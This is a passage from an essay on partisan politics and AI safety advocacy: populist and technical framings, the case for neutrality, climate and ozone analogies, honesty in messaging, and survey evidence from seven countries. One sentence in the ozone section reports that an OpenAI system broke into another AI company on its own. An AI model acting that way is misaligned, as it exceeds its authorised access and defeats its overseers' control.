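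The two sides are angry at the companies for partly different reasons. Kremer's complaints include social media companies banning Trump and silencing people who questioned official accounts of COVID-19, while Sanders's are mainly about wealth and power. A campaign can use both grievances as long as it does not have to say what the companies should do. For example, a Republican who wants less moderation of online speech and a Democrat who wants more might both sign a letter against "Big Tech".

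Attacks on billionaires can also drive away free-market conservatives. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who favours limited government shares Sanders's fear of technology oligarchs but is reluctant to call for new regulations and expects to disagree with him about solutions. Populist anger at the industry could also easily turn on AI safety groups, since technology fortunes pay for much of their work.

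Warnings about jobs are meant for workers in both parties. Bannon has been warning Trump's supporters about AI and jobs since at least 2025, and Sanders asks how people will feed their families without work. Although this message did well in the experiments and rankings covered earlier, the parties may draw different conclusions from it. The AFL-CIO wants stronger unions, which few Republicans in Congress support. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes a prediction that AI will mostly spare people who work with their hands, and that white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, will lose their jobs first. Republicans who believe this might see mass layoffs as a problem for Democrats.

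### Plain technical language

Another approach is to leave out party references and describe AI safety as an engineering problem. Nat Purser, whose institute wants auditors to check all developers of the most advanced models, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because their behaviour is harder to understand. A legislator from either party can accept that without taking a position on billionaires or the family. Supporters of this approach also favour standard tests of dangerous abilities and confidential incident reporting by companies, like that used by airlines, so that both parties argue from the same facts.

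Technical language works better with committee staff than with large audiences, and people who distrust experts may hear it as a demand to leave everything to an elite. It can also hide how serious the speaker thinks the danger is. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that policy organisations don't tell them because they worry too much about seeming respectable. Alfour started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to tell policymakers about the risk directly.

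### The case for neutrality

People who want AI safety to stay neutral between the parties argue roughly as follows:

1. **American issues become partisan almost by default.** Public health, for example, was once fairly neutral and is now the subject of bitter party conflict.
2. **Neither party has settled on a position on AI safety, so there is still time.** This was truer in 2025 than it is now, but Republicans remain divided.
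3. **Once an issue is partisan, opposition to it can become part of one party's identity.** The National Rifle Association turned from hunting towards defending the right to bear arms in 1977. Gun laws later moved to opposite extremes, with some states letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts take guns from people judged dangerous.
4. **AI safety cannot afford a hostile party.** If one party repealed the rules whenever it won, no protection would last long enough to prevent a disaster.
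5. **Campaigners can make this outcome less likely.** They can stay on good terms with researchers who study bias and discrimination in AI, a field many people associate with the left, without merging with them. They can also get experts and politicians from both sides to describe the problem in the same way.

The harm done by a party hostile to AI safety would depend on how many rules safety requires. Even on guns, most voters in both parties support some limits, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Similarly, a party that rejected AI safety would probably still accept a few measures. Those might be enough if preventing disaster takes only independent testing, but almost certainly not if it takes a worldwide halt.

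The claim about campaigners' influence seems weakest. Trump's embrace of the industry and the fight over data centres have probably divided the parties far more than anything AI safety groups did. If issues become partisan almost by default, a small movement may be unable to prevent it. But neutrality could still be worthwhile if it keeps even a few Republican senators open to supporting safety legislation.

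*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a related argument, using the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. If she also posts constantly about zoning reform, people will start to doubt that she takes the asteroid seriously. The essay argues that AI safety advocates have to take positions on licensing, export controls and treaties, because those are what they want from governments, but that sharing their opinions on immigration or the Middle East only loses them the trust of people who disagree. It recommends that organisations take no positions on issues outside AI safety, that people in public roles keep their other causes private, and that the movement deliberately cultivate champions on both left and right.

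The rules are easier for a think tank to follow than for a coalition. A union or a church has other causes, and its members would not want it to drop them. Some advocates also believe that AI risk and other problems share a cause, such as the concentration of power, so they would not accept that the subjects are separate. But an individual researcher gives up very little by following the rules, because sharing views on an unrelated subject such as zoning has no obvious benefit for AI safety.

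### The case for taking a side

Supporters of a partisan strategy point out that a party brings close to half of the voters, along with donors, volunteers, committee chairs and a national platform. It can pass laws alone when it has a majority, and can still act through states and agencies when it does not. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and the law survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. California and New York, both under Democratic governors, have already required large AI developers to report safety incidents.

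Neutrality also has drawbacks. A group that needs both parties may avoid criticising the politicians who block its bills, or may keep weakening a proposal to win over one more Republican. In a reply to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argues that avoiding the left was a serious mistake. Had people worried about AI joined the left, the reader says, they would have been warier of commercial motives, and fewer would have gone to work for companies that are now racing one another. The essay's defenders answer that much of the left either thinks AI does not work or cares mainly about present harms, so it would be a poor fit for a movement that expects AI to be transformative.

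Party conflict may also arise regardless of what campaigners do. Trump wrote in September that talk of AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", and a strategy that depends on his party's goodwill could fail even if campaigners make no mistakes. Carson predicts that every Democratic candidate for president in 2028 will support some kind of pause. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends finding and nominating a good candidate, which means working within a party, even for people who would prefer both parties to agree.

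Whether to court both parties or concentrate on one depends partly on how soon AI might become dangerous. Until the next president takes office in January 2029, a federal law needs either Trump's acceptance or enough Republican votes to override his veto. People who expect a catastrophe before then have a strong reason to court Republicans now, and quiet negotiation might help them more than rallies. In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill thought to let the government ask a court to stop a model's release. People who expect to have ten years could reasonably put more effort into winning over one party completely.

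Organisations can also divide the work, with a neutral institute drafting rules and briefing both parties while partisan groups work in primaries. But opponents may treat them as one movement, as critics of Humans First did, particularly if they share funders.

### Climate change and the ozone layer

Supporters of neutrality often cite climate change as a warning because it did not start as a party issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. At that time, Democratic and Republican voters gave similar answers when pollsters asked whether global warming had already begun, but a decade later they were more than 30 percentage points apart.

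*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives three explanations for why climate became a partisan issue. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened particular industries, which spent heavily for decades to present climate as a left-wing cause. The left already favored the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination. Climate activists also took up many other causes, which confirmed Republican suspicions that the climate was an excuse.

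The timing supports the first two explanations better than the third. The gap opened after the 1997 Kyoto treaty made costly limits on emissions a real possibility. Some of the best-known attempts to join climate to other causes, such as the 2019 Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with guaranteed jobs and healthcare, came when the parties were already far apart. More disciplined activists might have slowed the division but probably could not have prevented it. That is discouraging for AI safety, because its main proposals also threaten a rich industry and involve regulation and treaties.

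Critics of the comparison reply that climate policy advanced anyway. Many countries adopted strong policies with support from several parties, and solar power and batteries became cheap enough to appeal even to people who don't care about the climate. Even in the United States, Democrats passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 without Republican votes. But a Republican Congress cut many of them back in 2025, the kind of reversal that supporters of neutrality fear.

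The reply is less reassuring for AI than for climate. The United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries could make progress without it. But most of the leading AI companies are based there, and a deadlock in Washington would leave them largely unregulated. Any country's cut in carbon emissions also helps a little, whereas careful AI rules in nine countries might not help much if a company in a tenth loses control of its model. Finally, solar power became cheaper than coal, but we can't count on safe AI becoming cheaper than dangerous AI.

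The ozone layer is the best contrast with climate change. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83–0. In 2022, 21 Republican senators voted for an amendment to it, even though hardly any would support a climate bill. The evidence was striking, the few companies that made the chemicals could sell substitutes, and most consumers barely noticed the change.

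A few companies make the most powerful AI models, just as a few made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The organisers of the October 2025 statement propose a substitute for more general systems in the form of AI tools for specific problems in areas such as health and energy. Companies that expect to earn trillions from the general systems are unlikely to find that attractive. Evidence of AI's dangers as striking as the ozone hole could still emerge. After an OpenAI system broke into another AI company on its own, a Republican, Hawley, opened an investigation.

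### Emphasis and honesty

Nearly all of these strategies involve telling different people different things, which need not be dishonest as long as all of them are true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation in which the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. An advocate who fears extinction most may therefore be tempted to talk about jobs instead.

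Talking about jobs is fair if the advocate believes jobs are at risk and the proposed law would help. It is misleading if the law would do nothing for workers, or if the advocate denies having any other aim. An advocate who tells conservatives that a bill will help America beat China, and tells progressives that it is the first step to a treaty with China to slow down, is probably misleading at least one of them. Advocates can check for this by asking whether they would be comfortable if each audience heard what they told the other.

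Repeating a claim one thinks is exaggerated is harder to defend. Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced by predictions of collective ruin, but he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. He can honestly work with people who believe those predictions, but he should not present the predictions as his own view.

Advocates can also overstate poll results. When the Future of Life Institute launched the October 2025 statement, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race. The more relevant result was that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Citing that large majority instead would have given sceptical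 Republicans less reason for distrust.

Audiences may notice when an argument is chosen only to please them. Leicht warns that obvious political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. The critics of Humans First made a similar complaint, describing its conservatism as packaging for someone else's programme. Kremer says her concern about AI began with reports of chatbots manipulating children, and there is no good reason to doubt her. But she would not tell Transformer how much the Center had lent her group, and Humans First did not say whether it had other funders. Disclosing the loan amount and any other funders would have done the group little harm and made the accusation harder to sustain.

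## Evidence from other countries

American disputes over AI have a lot to do with particular people, such as Trump and Musk, so party may matter less to views of AI in other countries. Surveys abroad suggest that people on the left and right mostly agree that AI needs rules, but often disagree about which rules and who should make them. Many of these surveys measure ideology, which is not the same as party affiliation.

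### An experiment in seven countries

Some of the best evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). The study surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random.

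Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

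| Country | Safety, not innovation | Governments, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 (could be chance) |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (could be chance) | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 (could be chance) | 2 (could be chance) | 5 |
| China | 1 (could be chance) | 10 | −4 |

Across all seven countries, a safety aim raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. That figure somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. It implies that when the aims differed, people picked safety about 61% of the time overall, about 70% of the time in the United Kingdom and only about 51% in China. People in every country tended to prefer safety, but in India and China the preference was slight and just short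 of statistical significance.

Ideology made little difference to support for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. They measured ideology by asking whether incomes should be more equal, whether industry should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for people. After controls for age, education and other characteristics, people on the left scored only 0.13 points higher than people on the right, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. The researchers had also expected the left to support government control more than the right, but found only modest differences.

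This is good evidence against a general left-right divide over whether to regulate AI, but weaker evidence about any one country. The ideology results combine all seven countries, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. If left and right differed by half a point in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined difference would be 0.07 points. Gaps in opposite directions in two countries could also cancel out. An American who wants more equal incomes but votes for Trump would count as left-wing on these questions. However, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that people on the left favour government oversight while people on the right are more supportive of industry self-regulation.

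Social position seemed to matter more than ideology. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these. But some of this gap may reflect differences between countries. In the sample, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese people were in the high-income group, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. The group with all three advantages therefore probably includes many more Indians and Chinese people than the group with none.

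### Party and ideology in Germany

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) did ask about party, and found that it mattered in Germany. The survey, conducted in March 2024, asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans to rate how important four goals were to them when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats with other respondents in their country, controlling for ideology, age, gender, education, AI use and views on free speech.

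| Goal for an AI service | Greens in Germany | Democrats in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate, reliable results | +0.30 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Avoid illegal, dangerous or harmful content | +0.31 | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| Reduce bias | +0.40 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Encourage positive social values | +0.32 | +0.26 |

Controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the American parties, because most Democrats are fairly liberal and most Republicans fairly conservative. The results therefore don't show that Germans were more partisan about AI than Americans. On reducing bias, for example, Americans' ratings fell by 0.11 with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale, so a Democrat at 2 and a Republican at 6 would differ by about 0.5 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether the effect of party differed between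 the two countries and found a clear difference only on bias.

The German gaps are small, given that people's answers typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points. The comparison group also includes everyone from the far left to the far right, so the study can't show whether, for example, Christian Democrats differ from supporters of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Still, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that Green supporters would stand out, because the party had campaigned for strong rules against misinformation and hate speech online.

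Another German study found that people's opinions of the European Union's planned AI rules predicted their support for regulation better than party did. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German government's press office commissioned in June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for a party on the left, 88% among those who intended to vote for one on the right, and 84% among non-voters and others. It ranged from 93% among people who thought the planned EU rules were not strict enough to 73% among those who thought they were too strict.

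The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others. They report that views of the EU rules explained 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements, and voting intention 13.4%. Those figures are useful only for comparing the two, because the percentages in the previous paragraph imply that views of the EU rules explained 4% to 5% of all the variation in answers, and voting intention 1% to 3%. When nine in ten people agree, no characteristic separates supporters from opponents very well.

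The link between the two opinions is also less informative than it looks, because someone who opposes all legal requirements for AI will find the EU's rules too strict. About 77% of respondents had not heard of those rules before the interview, so many were probably expressing their general attitude to regulation in both answers. Party had some influence of its own among people who saw risks in AI, but Cremaschi and colleagues found no direct link between voting intention and support for regulation among those who saw opportunities.

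### British voters

British opinion divides by party on at least one AI policy, a tax on work done by AI. YouGov found that 47% of Britons supported such a tax and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, 38% among Conservatives and 34% among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Reform and the parties of the left differ by more than 20 points, about as much as American parties differ on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. But new taxes divide left and right on most subjects, so much of the British gap may be due to the policy being a tax.

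British voters who worry about AI may move right as well as left. *UK AI Compass*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion, found that voters who had left Labour since 2024 were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Defectors who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who no longer did tended to move to Reform. Diffusion concludes that anxiety about AI is reshaping the electoral map. I doubt the evidence supports this, because people unhappy with the government may worry more about many things, and AI may not be why they left Labour.

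In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the only message tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters presented regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology. American populists on the left and right make much the same argument.

Other polls are less useful because the headline figures from campaign groups are usually national totals, which don't show how much, if at all, views differ by party. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% of Britons favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, and in Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. For Canada, Japan and South Korea, polls on AI broken down by party are hard to find.

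### American and Chinese AI

Polls that break down foreign opinion of ChatGPT, Grok or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek by party are equally hard to find. The closest substitute is a question about which governments people trust to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 25 countries, mostly from the first four months of 2025. Across these countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

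Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that in 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. In Spain, 45% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 21% on the left. In Australia, the figures were 53% and 15%, a gap about twice the 18-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on the same question. Supporters of right-wing populist parties, including France's National Rally and Reform UK, also differed from other voters in how much they trusted the United States, and they often trusted the EU less. In Germany, 43% of AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

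These answers probably reflect opinions of governments more than of AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trump returned to office during the surveys, and the European right generally likes him more than the left does. In many countries, as in the United States, views of the national government's ability to regulate AI also depended on party or support for the governing coalition.

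Trust in China varied more by age. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted it more than people aged 50 and over did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted it, compared with 21% of the older group. Chinese AI may be less likely to become associated with one party in the United States, where Anderson and Bishop found that both parties distrusted China to oversee AI.

This evidence doesn't show what people think of particular chatbots. A Spanish conservative who trusts the US government to regulate AI may dislike Grok or never have heard of it. But if foreign voters come to associate American chatbots with Trump, these gaps between left and right suggest which side would object.

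### Chatbots and parties in Japan

Japan has a party closely identified with AI, Team Mirai, which the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025 to use AI and other technology to improve politics and government. The party is enthusiastic about AI and does not campaign on its dangers. It did well in the 2026 lower house election, but polls comparing its voters' views of AI safety with other voters' do not seem to be available.

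The same election shows that American complaints about chatbots may not apply in other countries. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models which party a voter should support, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. When the profiles gave no policy views, the models showed no consistent left-wing bias, and three of the five most often recommended the conservative governing party, the Liberal Democratic Party. Letting Grok search posts on X moved its recommendations slightly to the left, although many Americans associate X with the right.

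When a profile included left-wing views, all five models tended to recommend the Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. For instance, opposing a change to the constitution made that recommendation 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model. Miyazaki and Hall think this happened because the models can read the Communist Party's website and newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' software. A rival left-wing party would have at least as much reason to complain about this as a conservative one.

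### Why parties might matter less abroad

It is not certain that other countries have smaller partisan divides over AI than the United States. The partisan gaps in Britain on an AI tax and in Australia on trust in the United States are both wide by American standards. The clearest evidence of agreement between parties abroad is on whether to regulate AI at all, and most Republicans and Democrats agree on that too. The available evidence can only partly test the four common explanations for a smaller divide.

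Having several parties may give voters a less clear signal about which side they are on, but the parties can evidently still form two camps. In YouGov's poll, supporters of the three parties on the left were within 3 points of one another, and Conservative and Reform voters were within 4. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about party, so their study can't show how common this is.

The explanation that fewer leaders have taken sides fits Zaller's account and gets some support from the German Greens, whose supporters stood out after the party had taken a clear position on digital rules. However, people who already wanted strict rules may have been drawn to the Greens. A panel survey like the New Zealand flag study could show whether supporters adopted the party's position or already held it. Battiston and colleagues also tested their speeches in Germany and Italy, but the speeches named no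 party, so the results can't show which happened.

In the conjoint study, only Americans and Chinese people, whose countries lead in AI, did not prefer international rules to national ones. But a large industry does not seem to make the public put innovation first. Safety mattered more to Americans and Britons than to Brazilians and South Africans, whose countries have much smaller AI industries. These comparisons cannot show whether a rich industry divides the parties by giving money to one side and angering the other, because the United States is the only country here with both competing parties and AI companies on that scale.

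One reason people may not be divided over AI is that they rarely think about it. That could be true in South Korea, where 21% had heard or read a lot about AI in the survey by Poushter and colleagues, but it is a poor explanation for Japan (53%), France (52%) or Germany (51%), which were all ahead of the United States (47%). People can know about AI without voting on it, though. In January 2026, only 8% of people in Britain named technology and AI among the things their government was most focused on (YouGov, 2026). But very few Americans vote on AI either, and their opinions have still sorted by party.

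Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI would be a good basis for a better test, because Pew has already asked it in all 25 countries. If researchers repeated the survey every year and compared the answers by party, they could see whether gaps between parties opened in countries where leaders had taken sides but not in others.
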